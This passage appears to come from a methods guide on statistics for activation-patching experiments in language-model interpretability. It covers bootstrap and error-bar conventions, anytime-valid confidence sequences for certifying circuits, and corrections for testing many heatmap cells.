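| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | about 96% |

BCa does not help when every value in the sample is zero. The remedy is to use more prompts or to deliberately include those on which the head should fire.

Heavy tails cause similar trouble at larger sample sizes. If a few rare prompts account for much of the mean effect, a sample without them gives a narrow interval in the wrong place, and the interval from a sample that includes one depends heavily on that prompt. About 35% of the resamples for head A leave out pair 6, and the mean of the other nine effects is 0.81. Rerunning the bootstrap without the largest effect exposes this dependence and requires no further model runs.

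### Recovery ratios

One pair with a tiny gap between its clean and corrupted runs can dominate an average recovery and widen the bootstrap interval. Suppose nine pairs each have a gap of 6 logits and a gain of 3, for a recovery of 0.5. The tenth has a gap of 0.1 and a gain of 1, for a recovery of 10.

| Summary | Estimate | 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ten recoveries | 1.45 | 0.50 to 3.35 |
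| Total gain divided by total gap | 0.52 | 0.50 to 0.57 |

One end of the upper interval comes from resamples that omit the tenth pair, and the other from resamples that include it three times. For the ratio of totals, which equals the ratio of means, each resample has to use the same drawn pairs for the gains and the gaps. The ratio of means gives more weight to pairs with large gaps, so it estimates a different quantity, but this drawback is usually worth accepting. Im and colleagues define recovery this way, dividing an average loss by an average distance.

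When all the denominators are large, the two summaries agree. In one setting of the chart study, patching the top of the bar recovered 0.912 on average and patching the whole bar recovered 0.950, a ratio of 0.960. The mean of the ratios for individual questions was also 0.960. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of number comparison, averages recoveries over examples with mean gaps of 10 to 13 logits, so the risk there is probably small.

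Researchers should still look at the smallest gaps. Niu and colleagues checked that none was below 0.000001, which prevents division by zero but would allow a gap as small as 0.01. Keeping only questions that the model answered correctly on both charts protected them better, because the preferred answer then normally flips between the two runs.

*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) patches models that score whether two passages share an author. Some scoring methods produced gaps so small that dividing by them turned slight changes into enormous percentages. The main figures therefore show how often the patched model ranks the right passage above the wrong one. This measure has no denominator, but it can't distinguish a narrow margin from a wide one. Reporting the effect in raw logits also avoids the denominator, and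 it preserves the size of the effect.

### What an error bar shows

Patching papers draw three different quantities as error bars. For the earlier component with an average effect of 0.30 logits and a standard deviation of 1.2, they would look like this:

| Error bar | With 100 pairs | With 400 pairs | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | ±1.20 | ±1.20 | How much the effect varies between prompts |
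| One standard error | ±0.12 | ±0.06 | How much the mean would vary between samples |
| 95% confidence interval | ±0.24 | ±0.12 | A range of plausible values for the mean |

The standard deviation makes this component look like noise, but the 95% interval for 100 pairs, 0.06 to 0.54, excludes zero. A bar of one standard error can lead readers to underestimate the uncertainty, because they may take it for a 95% interval when it covers the true mean only about 68% of the time.

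*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports patching results for a model that switches from English to French after a hidden trigger phrase. Its figure shows one standard deviation across 100 prompts. Patching the last layer's MLP recovers 62% ± 8%, which the text describes as about six standard errors above zero. If 8 points is the standard deviation, the standard error is 0.8 points and the effect is nearly 78 standard errors above zero. For an attention layer that recovers 22% ± 15%, the 95% interval would be roughly 19% to 25% if the prompts are independent, much narrower than ±15 points.

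*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a mean effect of 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.96, and cites that spread as one reason for seeing no localised site. The spread shows that the effect is inconsistent between questions, but whether the mean is distinguishable from zero also depends on the number of questions. The mean would be one standard error from zero with nine questions and two with 36. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) also reports standard deviations, over 16 pairs per model. Dividing a standard deviation by 4 gives the standard error, and multiplying that by 2.13, the t multiplier for 16 values, gives the half-width of the 95% confidence interval. The interval is therefore a little over half as long as the standard deviation bar.

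*Semantic Gravity Wells* uses one-standard-error bands in its figures on attention and layer-by-layer predictions, and 95% bootstrap bands in its patching figure. The captions identify the type of band, but a reader who compares the figures by eye will think the patching results are less certain than they are. Cui and colleagues use 95% percentile bootstrap bands for all their patching curves.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reprints a conference checklist under which authors should state whether an error bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error, how they calculated it and what source of variation it captures. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate. Percentile intervals for a mean avoid this problem because an average of possible values always stays within their range.

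### A proposed scale for stability

Mechanistic Validity's *F01 — Bootstrap Stability*, a web page describing a test for circuit evaluations, proposes dividing the bootstrap standard error by the absolute value of the mean. It reads the result as follows:

| Standard error / mean | Reading | Pairs needed at CV 0.5 | Pairs needed at CV 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Highly stable | 278 | 1,112 |
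| 0.03 to 0.10 | Acceptable | 25 | 100 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Unstable | 7 | 25 |
| Above 0.20 | Unreliable | – | – |

The numbers of pairs follow from the fact that the ratio is roughly CV/√n. They are the smallest samples expected to reach each band.

The cut-offs are conventions that don't follow from any statistical result. Elsewhere on the same page, anything below 0.05 counts as highly stable, a threshold that would require only about 100 pairs, rather than 278, at a CV of 0.5.

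The scale measures relative precision, so it suits a circuit's faithfulness score, which is normally well above zero, better than it suits heatmap cells with means near zero. Even head A, whose effect is clearly positive, falls in the lowest band with a ratio of 0.21.

### What the interval leaves out

A bootstrap over prompts varies only the prompts and holds the rest of the experiment fixed. *Semantic Apertures*, for example, states that its intervals are conditional on the model checkpoints and image materials it evaluated. In a patching study, the fixed parts include the model, the metric, the corruption method and, unless the bootstrap draws them, the templates.

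These choices can matter far more than the interval suggests. Niu and colleagues had to decide which image tokens count as covering the top of a bar. A coarser rule raised the bar top's mean recovery from 0.783 to 0.912 in the same model, on the same 500 questions. Switching to another model, InternVL3.5-8B, gave 0.936. The interval for their main comparison extends about 0.024 either side, and both changes are more than five times that distance.

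A researcher has to repeat the experiment with other templates, corruptions and models to cover such choices, and report each result separately. Resampling three or four models would not produce a useful interval, for the same reason that resampling five prompts does not.

The separate results may show different mechanisms as well as different effect sizes. Cui and colleagues found that the vision encoder supplies most of the information about object order in Qwen2-VL-7B, the model in their main figures. In Pixtral-12B, the language model appears to build that information itself in layers 8 to 17, with little contribution from the encoder. Narrower confidence bands around the Qwen curves would not have revealed this difference.

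## Intervals for experiments that are checked while they run

Researchers often add prompt pairs to a patching experiment after seeing early results. For example, a researcher might patch 100 pairs, see that the 95% interval only just includes zero, and add another 400. The t and bootstrap intervals described so far assume that the sample size doesn't depend on the results, so adding pairs this way lowers their chance of containing the mean effect to below 95%.

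### Why repeated looks break an ordinary interval

Suppose a component has a true mean effect of zero. A researcher computes an ordinary 95% interval after 100, 500 and 1,000 pairs, and stops as soon as one excludes zero. Each interval has a 5% chance of excluding zero, but the chance that at least one does is about 12%. It would be 14% if each look used separate data, so the overlap between samples lowers it only slightly. Stopping this way also tends to exaggerate the effect, because the researcher is most likely to stop when chance has pushed the average away from zero.

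The false positive rate rises with the number of looks. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, cites calculations by Armitage and colleagues in which the rate reaches 14.2% after five evenly spaced looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that a researcher who keeps sampling until p falls below the threshold has a false positive rate of 100%.

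*CELEUS* (2026), which proposes intervals for language-model benchmarks, warns that stopping once the interval is narrow enough can also reduce coverage, even though this rule ignores where the average lies. For the earlier head that fires on one prompt in ten, the first 20 effects are all zero in 12% of experiments. The interval then has zero width, so the researcher stops and wrongly reports an average effect of zero.

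A researcher who can plan when to check the results can limit false positives by using a stricter threshold at each check. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives an example with ten checks, where an unadjusted 5% threshold produces nearly 20% false positives and a threshold of 1.07% brings the rate back to 5%. For three evenly spaced checks, the Pocock correction uses a threshold of 2.21% each time, which makes every interval about 17% wider. The O'Brien–Fleming correction is very strict at the first check but widens the last interval by only 2%. Software can recalculate these thresholds for unevenly spaced checks, such as at sample sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000. Some versions let the schedule change during the study, as long as the results don't influence the timing.

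### Declaring the claim and bounding the score

Interpretability researchers rarely plan in advance when they will check the results of a running experiment. Certified Interventional Fidelity, which Asiaee presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, provides intervals that stay valid however often researchers check.

The first step is to declare two distributions. The input distribution is the population of prompt pairs, and the intervention distribution is the rule for choosing what to patch. If the claim is about one attention head, the rule always picks that head, but if it covers many possible interventions, the rule must set how often each one is chosen.

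The second choice can change the answer substantially. Asiaee removed the 256 units that varied least across images from a 512-unit layer of a small image classifier. Asiaee then swapped some of the remaining units' values between two images, in both the reduced network and the original, and counted how often the two networks made the same prediction. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

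The next step is to clip each pair's recovery, the score in activation patching, to the range from 0 to 1. A known range allows guarantees that hold at every sample size and for any distribution of scores, which neither the t interval nor the bootstrap can provide.

### One look or unlimited looks

For n independent scores and a sample size fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the sample mean with half-width

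√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

Here log is the natural logarithm and δ is the permitted chance of missing the true mean, 0.05 for a 95% interval. To get a half-width of ε, the researcher needs

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Hoeffding's rule requires 738 samples for a 95% interval of ±0.05, whatever the standard deviation of the scores, because it depends only on their range. The ordinary formula would require 385 samples if the standard deviation were 0.5, the largest possible on this scale, and only 16 if it were 0.1.

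A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true mean. A researcher can therefore stop at any point, for any reason. Asiaee's simplest version divides δ among all possible looks, giving the look after n samples the share

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Putting δₙ in place of δ in Hoeffding's formula gives the half-width at each n. The table compares these half-widths with those for a single look and for three planned looks at δ/3 each.

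| Samples | One look | Three planned looks | Unlimited looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.155 | 0.259 |
| 500 | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.129 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.095 |
| 2,000 | 0.030 | – | 0.070 |

Allowing unlimited checks of the results during a run roughly doubles the width of the interval, while allowing three planned checks widens it by only 14%. A researcher who plans to check after 100, 500 and 1,000 prompts should say so beforehand and use the narrower intervals.

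Some of the extra width needed to allow unlimited looks comes from this way of dividing δ. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) gives another formula that allows unlimited looks. For scores between 0 and 1, its half-width at 2,000 samples is about 0.046, compared with 0.070 from dividing δ.

### Betting against each possible mean

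Hoeffding intervals are wide mainly because they allow for the most variable scores possible. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed confidence sequences that adapt to the variation in the data. They treat each candidate value m for the true mean as a game. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each score before seeing it. After n scores Y₁ to Yₙ, the capital is

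Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

The bet λ can depend on earlier scores but not on the next one. A positive bet increases the capital when the score is above m, and a negative bet increases it when the score is below m. If m is the true mean, no betting strategy increases the capital on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the capital ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. For a 95% interval, 1/δ is 20, so a gambler who turns 1 into 20 has good evidence that m is wrong. The confidence sequence contains every m for which the capital has not reached 20.

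Low variance makes these intervals narrow because it allows larger bets. Suppose a candidate m is 0.05 below the true mean. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the best constant bet is about 0.2. The capital then grows by around 0.5% per score and takes about 600 scores to reach 20. A bet of 0.5 would gradually shrink the capital toward zero. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same bet of 0.5 raises the capital by 2.3% per score, and it reaches 20 after about 130 scores.

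For a closely related interval with a fixed sample size n, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give a half-width that approaches σ√(2·log(2/δ)/n) as n grows, where σ is the standard deviation. This equals Hoeffding's half-width when σ is 0.5 and is a fifth of it when σ is 0.1.

Asiaee adjusts the bet after each score with a rule called the Online Newton Step and keeps it between −0.5 and 0.5. This limit sets a minimum sample size. To show that a mean is above 0.90, the gambler bets against m = 0.90. Even a perfect score of 1 then multiplies the capital by at most 1.05, so the capital needs at least 62 scores to reach 20. The first bets are smaller, which raises the total to 64, the number Asiaee reports for an image classifier with no units removed. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest limits that would allow a bet of up to 0.83 in this case. The capital would then reach 20 after 38 perfect scores, but a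 single score of 0 would reduce it by 75% rather than 45%.

### Certifying circuits on the IOI task

Asiaee tested five circuits in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, restoring the clean activations of 3 to 13 attention heads in the corrupted run. A circuit counts as certified at 0.90 when the lower end of its 95% confidence sequence reaches 0.90. The table shows how many samples certification took, with a maximum of 2,000.

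| Heads | Mean recovery | ≥ 0.90, Hoeffding | ≥ 0.90, betting | ≥ 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | not reached | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | not reached | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The Hoeffding intervals certified none of the circuits at 0.95. Certifying the 13-head circuit with them would take about 25,000 samples at the observed mean. With 2,000 samples, the half-widths were about 0.070 for the Hoeffding intervals and 0.005 for the betting intervals.

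Most of that gain comes from replacing an unusually cautious method. If the recoveries had a standard deviation of 0.1, an ordinary interval from 2,000 pairs would be about ±0.004, as narrow as the betting interval. The betting interval can also be checked at any time, and its guarantee doesn't rely on a normal approximation. These advantages add little width with this many samples, but they add more in small experiments, where the limit on bets alone requires 64 samples.

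Asiaee recommends comparing two circuits by running both on the same samples and computing a confidence sequence for the difference. In the image classifier, two ways of simplifying the network differed by 0.033. The Hoeffding interval, with a half-width of 0.067, included zero, but the betting interval, with a half-width of 0.016, did not.

Asiaee also checked how often the confidence sequences contained the true value, using 500 repeated runs on the image classifier. In the hardest test, a simulated researcher looked after every ten samples and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a value chosen beforehand. The paper's main text gives a range of 0.930 to 1.000 for betting and describes it as always at or above the nominal level. Next to the 95% intervals in the rest of the paper, 0.930 looks like a failure, but the appendix shows that it belongs to a 90% interval:

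| Nominal level | Coverage with repeated looks, betting |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.930 |
| 95% | 0.966 |
| 99% | 0.992 |

When samples came from the declared distribution and no such stopping rule was used, the betting intervals had coverage between 0.996 and 1.000. The Hoeffding intervals had coverage of 1.000 in every test, so they were wider than necessary.

### Sampling more where failures are likely

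Once a few interventions have failed, a researcher may want to try more like them. A plain average would then describe the new mixture of interventions rather than the declared one. Asiaee's remedy is to draw a share 1 − α of the interventions from the declared distribution and a share α from one aimed at likely failures. Each score then gets the weight

w = probability under the declared distribution / probability under the mixture

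The weights can't exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 1.43 when α is 0.3.

Suppose 90% of the declared interventions score 0.95 and the other 10% score 0.45, for a mean of 0.90. If α is 0.3 and all the extra draws go to low-scoring interventions, low scores make up 37% of the sample and the plain average drops to 0.765. Weighting the high scores by 0.9/0.63 = 1.43 and the low scores by 0.1/0.37 = 0.27 restores the mean of 0.90. The researcher can keep changing the extra draws as results come in, as long as each choice comes before the score it affects.

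The weights correct the average but can add a lot of variance. In this example, they raise the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.60. Certification can therefore take longer, and it did in Asiaee's experiments. For the image classifier with half of a layer removed, certifying 90% agreement took 131 samples with adaptive sampling and 64 without. Part of the delay comes from the limit on bets. The method divides the weighted scores by 1.43 to fit them between 0 and 1, which makes each win smaller. Even with no disagreements, this raises the minimum from 64 samples to 90. With α at 0.7, the median over three runs was 255 samples.

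Asiaee concludes that adaptive sampling is more useful for finding failures than for certifying success. The evidence that it helps find failures is thin. In five matched runs, the task was to show that a poor simplification agreed with the original network less than 70% of the time. Ordinary sampling needed a median of 88 samples. Adaptive sampling, which was based on past failures, needed a median of 118, although it was faster in three of the five runs. When the task was to certify a simplification just above the 90% threshold, ordinary sampling needed a median of 1,217 samples and adaptive sampling needed 3,800.

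*CELEUS* shows that adaptive sampling can reduce the number of evaluations needed when it targets questions whose scores are hard to predict, rather than failures. It predicts the score of every benchmark question in advance and uses these predictions for the questions not yet evaluated. It then samples most heavily where the predictions seem likely to be wrong, and applies weights only to the prediction errors. If the predictions are good, the errors are small and the weights add little variance. The method reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated samples than the baselines. In patching, the gradient estimates from attribution patching could serve as the predictions, but the *CELEUS* experiments cover only benchmarks.

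### Clipping and the choice of metric

Clipping recoveries to between 0 and 1 changes the estimand, and the change matters most for weak components. Suppose a patch has a recovery of 0.2 on half the pairs and −0.2 on the other half. The mean recovery is 0 before clipping and 0.1 after. Given enough pairs, a confidence sequence for the clipped mean would exclude zero even though the component has no effect on average. Near full recovery, clipping biases the mean downward instead. For example, recoveries of 0.8 and 1.2 average 1 before clipping and 0.9 after.

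Asiaee defends clipping by arguing that extreme values can come from interventions that push the model into unnatural states. That justifies limiting a recovery of 50, but not removing every negative value. A range from −1 to 2 would preserve most of the ordinary variation, but it is three times as wide as 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's rule would require 6,640 samples instead of 738 for the same ±0.05. A betting interval depends less on the range, so it should need a smaller increase in samples.

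Raw logit differences are unbounded. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives a method that handles such data without clipping and produces intervals whose width depends on the variance. Its guarantee is approximate and improves as the sample grows, so the method is better suited to experiments where checking starts after 100 pairs than after ten.

All these methods also require the expected score of the next pair to equal the mean being estimated, whatever the earlier scores were. A script that works through one template at a time breaks this condition, because the first 100 scores all come from the first template. Drawing each prompt at random from the declared distribution avoids the problem.

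A confidence interval can be valid even if the metric is poorly chosen, so certification can't show whether the metric was the right one. Asiaee measured agreement between a simplified image classifier and the original in two ways, with half of the internal values swapped on average. Agreement was 0.674 when measured by counting matching predictions and 0.578 when measured by a score based on the difference between the predicted probabilities, and the two confidence sequences did not overlap.

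The IOI results similarly leave open how the model chooses the name. The three heads in the circuit are name movers, which copy the chosen name to the output. Restoring their clean activations supplies an answer that the rest of the network has already computed. A certified recovery above 0.95 therefore establishes only that these heads pass that answer to the output.

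## Testing every cell of a heatmap

A sweep over 12 layers and 15 token positions produces 180 average effects. If no component has any mean effect and a researcher tests each average against zero at p < .05, about nine cells will still pass (180 × 0.05) and look like real effects on the heatmap. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.99%.

The count of tests should include only cells whose effect can differ from zero. In GPT-2 and similar models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Patching a position before the first difference between the two prompts therefore replaces an activation with an identical copy. In the TransformerLens example, ten of the 17 tokens come before the second "Mary", so at least 120 of the 204 cells have an effect of exactly zero on that pair. Leaving them out reduces the number of tests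 to 84 or fewer, and is legitimate because the exclusion follows from the design of the prompts. Leaving out cells because their effects look small would hide tests the researcher has effectively already run.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

Brain imaging has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan. Sixteen voxels passed at p < .001, compared with about eight expected by chance, and some of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. After correction for the number of tests, none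 passed, even at a lenient level of 0.25.

Those 16 voxels had passed a threshold 50 times stricter than .05, so a small fixed p-value does not replace a correction for multiple comparisons. Bogdan's recommended p < .001 works better on a sweep of 180 cells, where it lets through an average of 0.18 false positives. On the 130,000 voxels of a typical human scan, it would let through an average of 130. Even so, Bennett, Wolford and Miller found in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging* that 25% to 30% of the brain-imaging articles in each of six major journals in 2008 used uncorrected thresholds.

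*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeated the demonstration on BERT, a 2018 language model, with random weights. It fed the network 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens. It then tested whether each principal component of a layer (a direction along which the activations vary strongly) correlated with the sentiment of the sentence. In a grid of layers and components, some cells passed at p < .05 although the network had learned nothing. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to pass.

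The experiment deliberately omitted a correction for multiple comparisons, and according to the paper, these weak correlations would probably not survive one. It replaced no activations, so it tested correlations rather than patching effects, but the arithmetic of running many tests is the same for both.

### Three corrections applied to one list

Suppose a small sweep has eight cells. The table lists their p-values in order, with the threshold each method applies at the 5% level.

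| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .0001 | .00625 | .00625 | .00625 |
| 2 | .003 | .00625 | .00714 | .01250 |
| 3 | .009 | .00625 | .00833 | .01875 |
| 4 | .02 | .00625 | .01000 | .02500 |
| 5 | .028 | .00625 | .01250 | .03125 |
| 6 | .04 | .00625 | .01667 | .03750 |
| 7 | .3 | .00625 | .02500 | .04375 |
| 8 | .7 | .00625 | .05000 | .05000 |
| **Cells kept** | **6 without correction** | **2** | **2** | **5** |

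The **Bonferroni correction** tests each cell at a significance threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the chances for the separate tests, so the family-wise error rate is at most 5%, regardless of how the cells are related.

**Holm** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here it stops at .009, which is above .00833. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never keeps fewer cells, but the gain is usually small. After 20 rejections in a sweep of 180 cells, its threshold has risen only from .00028 to .00031.

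**Benjamini–Hochberg** compares the p-value at rank i with i × 0.05/8, finds the last rank that passes, here rank 5, and keeps every cell up to that rank. It can therefore keep a cell whose p-value is above its own threshold. If the fourth p-value were .027, it would be above its threshold of .025, but the fifth would still pass and the method would keep both cells.

Benjamini–Hochberg keeps more cells because it controls the false discovery rate. On average over repeated experiments, at most 5% of the cells it keeps are false positives, but any one heatmap may contain several. The false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate if no component has an effect, because every discovery is then false, but the two rates differ when many effects are real.

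*LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of methods for auditing language models, compared the corrections using benchmark data that had effects planted in known cells. Holm flagged almost the same cells as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much larger share of the cells it flagged were false positives.

Benjamini–Hochberg is the better choice when the cells that pass form a shortlist of components to test again on new prompts, because a few false positives then do little harm. A paper that makes a claim about one particular cell should use Holm or another method that controls the family-wise error rate.

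Either way, the heatmap can still show every effect, with an outline around the cells that remain significant after correction. Bennett, Wolford and Miller suggest a similar compromise for brain scans, using one colour for results that pass an uncorrected threshold and another for those that also pass a corrected one.

### The cost in prompts

A stricter threshold makes real effects harder to detect. For a component with a CV of 5, a single test needs about 196 prompt pairs for 80% power. Bonferroni over 180 cells lowers the threshold to .00028, which raises the multiplier in the power formula from 1.96 to 3.63:

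n = (3.63 + 0.84)² × 25 ≈ 500

An experiment with only 196 pairs would detect this component about 20% of the time after correction. Power also depends on the type of correction. Bennett, Wolford and Miller simulated an image of 10,000 pixels, a quarter of which contained signal. Power was 0.80 without correction, 0.54 with false discovery rate control and 0.16 with Bonferroni correction.

The required sample size grows slowly with the number of tests because the tails of a normal distribution are thin. Going from one test to 180 multiplies the sample size by about 2.5, and going from 180 to 10,000 raises it only from 500 prompts to about 730. When more prompts are easy to get, collecting them is usually better than weakening a strict correction.

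The Bonferroni correction also gives confidence intervals that contain all 180 true means at once in at least 95% of experiments. They extend 3.63 standard errors on either side of the average instead of 1.96, which makes them 85% wider. With 30 pairs, the t distribution raises the 3.63 to about 4.1. The percentile bootstrap is poorly suited to these intervals, because with 10,000 resamples each end would depend on the one or two most extreme resampled averages.

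### Why neighbouring cells are correlated

Cells in a heatmap share their prompt pairs, so a pair that produces unusually large effects in one cell tends to produce them in many. Results at neighbouring layers are even more closely related, because the residual stream at layer 6 is the stream at layer 5 plus a small change, and patching one has nearly the same effect as patching the other. False positives therefore tend to form vertical streaks, which a reader can easily mistake for a signal that persists across layers.

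Bonferroni remains valid when cells are correlated, but it becomes too strict. In the extreme case where all 12 layers in each column gave identical effects, the 180 cells would amount to 15 different tests. A threshold of .0033 would then be enough, which is twelve times the Bonferroni threshold for 180 tests.

*Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), a set of notes on statistics, points out that independence alone would not justify a looser threshold. For 180 independent tests, the exact threshold is .000285, compared with Bonferroni's .000278. The threshold can be much looser only if the tests are positively associated.

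Benjamini–Hochberg is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. Roughly, a small p-value in a cell with no effect must not make small p-values elsewhere less likely. Two-sided tests on the same prompts probably come close to meeting this condition. The Benjamini–Yekutieli method works under any dependence, but it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 180 cells the divisor is 5.8. In the list of eight p-values, the method keeps only two.

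*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), a study of the structure of neural representations, tried Bonferroni and both false discovery methods on its data. The results hardly differed, so the rest of the study used Bonferroni, the strictest of the three. The same comparison takes seconds to run on a heatmap.

### A test that uses the correlation

The sign-flip maximum-statistic test controls the family-wise error rate and takes the correlation from the data. It needs only the table of effects already stored for the bootstrap:

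1. Compute each cell's t value, which is its mean effect divided by its standard error.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt pair. On tails, reverse the sign of every effect in that row.
3. Recompute all the t values and record the largest absolute value anywhere in the heatmap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 9,999 times, and add the largest absolute t value from the original data to the list.
5. For each cell, the corrected p-value is the share of the 10,000 recorded maxima that are at least as large as the cell's own absolute t value.

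A heatmap contains a false positive only if the largest t value among the inactive cells exceeds the threshold. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, uses this to justify basing the threshold on the distribution of the maximum. It also explains that images should be rearranged whole to preserve the dependence between their parts. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* applies the sign-flip version to brain recordings, flipping the sign of each participant's entire curve rather than of separate points on it. In patching, the prompt pair takes the place of the participant.

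The ten effects listed earlier for heads A and B have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs, few enough to check them all. Head A has a t value of 4.43. Only the original signs and their complete reversal produce a maximum that large, so its corrected p-value is 2/1,024 = .002. Head B has a t value of 3.83. Two more combinations produce a maximum at least that large, because head A's t value is 3.93 when pair 4 alone is reversed and equally large in magnitude when every other pair is reversed instead. Head B's corrected p-value is therefore 4/1,024 = .004. Bonferroni would give .004 for both heads.

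The number of pairs limits how small a p-value can be. With five pairs, the smallest possible two-sided value is 2/32 = .0625, so the test cannot reach .05.

Using t values rather than average effects keeps the noisiest cells from dominating the maximum. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) recommends statistics of this kind because their distribution is similar across an image. It also explains that sign flipping assumes the values in a cell with no effect are independent and distributed symmetrically around zero. Values from prompts that share a template are not independent, so the researcher should flip the signs of all values from that template together.

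The sign-flip test assumes that effects are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, and when they aren't, it can produce many false positives in small samples. Suppose patching a component adds 0.9 logits on one pair in ten and subtracts 0.1 on the rest, for a true mean of zero. With ten pairs, 35% of samples contain none of the rare pairs, so every effect in them is −0.1. In those samples the test gives p = .002, which makes the false positive rate at least 35% instead of 5%. With 100 pairs, the rate falls to about 7%. A histogram of effects for each cell that passes the test is a quick way to find this problem.

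### False discovery control does not apply to one region

Suppose Benjamini–Hochberg, run at a false discovery rate of 5%, keeps 40 cells in a heatmap. Thirty-eight lie in two columns with obvious effects, and the other two are isolated. That rate allows an average of two false positives among 40 discoveries, so both isolated cells could be false even if the method is working correctly. The 5% rate applies to the 40 cells as a group, so a researcher can't claim it for the two isolated cells alone.

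*False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (Winkler, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) gives this warning for regions of a brain map and also for the direction of effects. In one simulation of 2,000 independent tests, a quarter had negative effects and none had positive effects. Benjamini–Hochberg kept the overall false discovery rate at 4.0%, but 99.9% of the simulated maps contained at least one positive discovery, which was necessarily false. The equivalent mistake in patching would be to find many cells that restore the right answer and then interpret the few that appear to suppress it.

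A procedure that controls the family-wise error rate for the whole map also controls it for every part of the map. If the chance of any false positive among 180 cells is at most 5%, the chance of one in a particular column is also at most 5%. A researcher who uses Holm's method or the maximum-statistic test can therefore discuss a single region.

Winkler and colleagues recommend a procedure by Benjamini and Bogomolov for researchers who want to draw local conclusions while controlling the false discovery rate. The researcher divides the map into sets, such as the 15 token positions, and screens each set separately. If three of the 15 sets contain at least one discovery, the researcher then runs Benjamini–Hochberg within each of those three at a level of 0.05 × 3/15 = 0.01. This controls the average false discovery rate across the selected sets. In the simulation with no positive effects,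 dividing the tests by direction and applying this procedure reduced the false discovery rate on the positive side from 99.9% to 5.5%.

### Is zero the right null hypothesis?

All these corrections apply to tests of whether a mean effect is exactly zero. In a trained network, it rarely is, except in cells before the first difference between the prompts, because almost every component affects later components to some extent. If the effects in a cell have a mean of 0.02 logits and a standard deviation of 0.5, 10,000 prompt pairs give a standard error of 0.005 and a p-value of about .00006, which passes a Bonferroni correction over 180 tests. With enough prompts, almost the whole heatmap would be significant, and the result would depend more on the size of the dataset than on the network.

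Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, had this problem in an analysis of weights rather than patching. Wang measured how closely the output directions of each attention head in GPT-2 align with the input directions of later heads. 47% of the pairs were significantly more aligned than randomly oriented heads would be, too many for a useful map. Wang therefore compared each pair with the typical pair of the same kind and the same number of layers apart. After Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections (3.7%) remained significant.

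A heatmap could use the same approach, comparing each cell with the median and spread of the others. This identifies cells that are unusual for the network, rather than every cell that has an effect. It works only if most cells are ordinary, because a large group of active cells would widen the spread and make those cells harder to detect.

### Testing for effects large enough to matter

A more direct solution is to choose a smallest effect of interest, δ, before looking at the results. The null hypothesis becomes that the mean effect lies between −δ and δ, and the test statistic is

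t = (|average effect| − δ) / standard error

If the earlier component, with an average effect of 0.30 logits and a standard deviation of 1.2, is measured on 400 pairs, its standard error is 0.06 and its average effect is 5 standard errors from zero. Testing against δ = 0.10 instead of zero lowers t to 3.3 and gives a one-sided p-value of about .0004. This is strong evidence in a single test, but it just misses the Bonferroni threshold for 180 cells.

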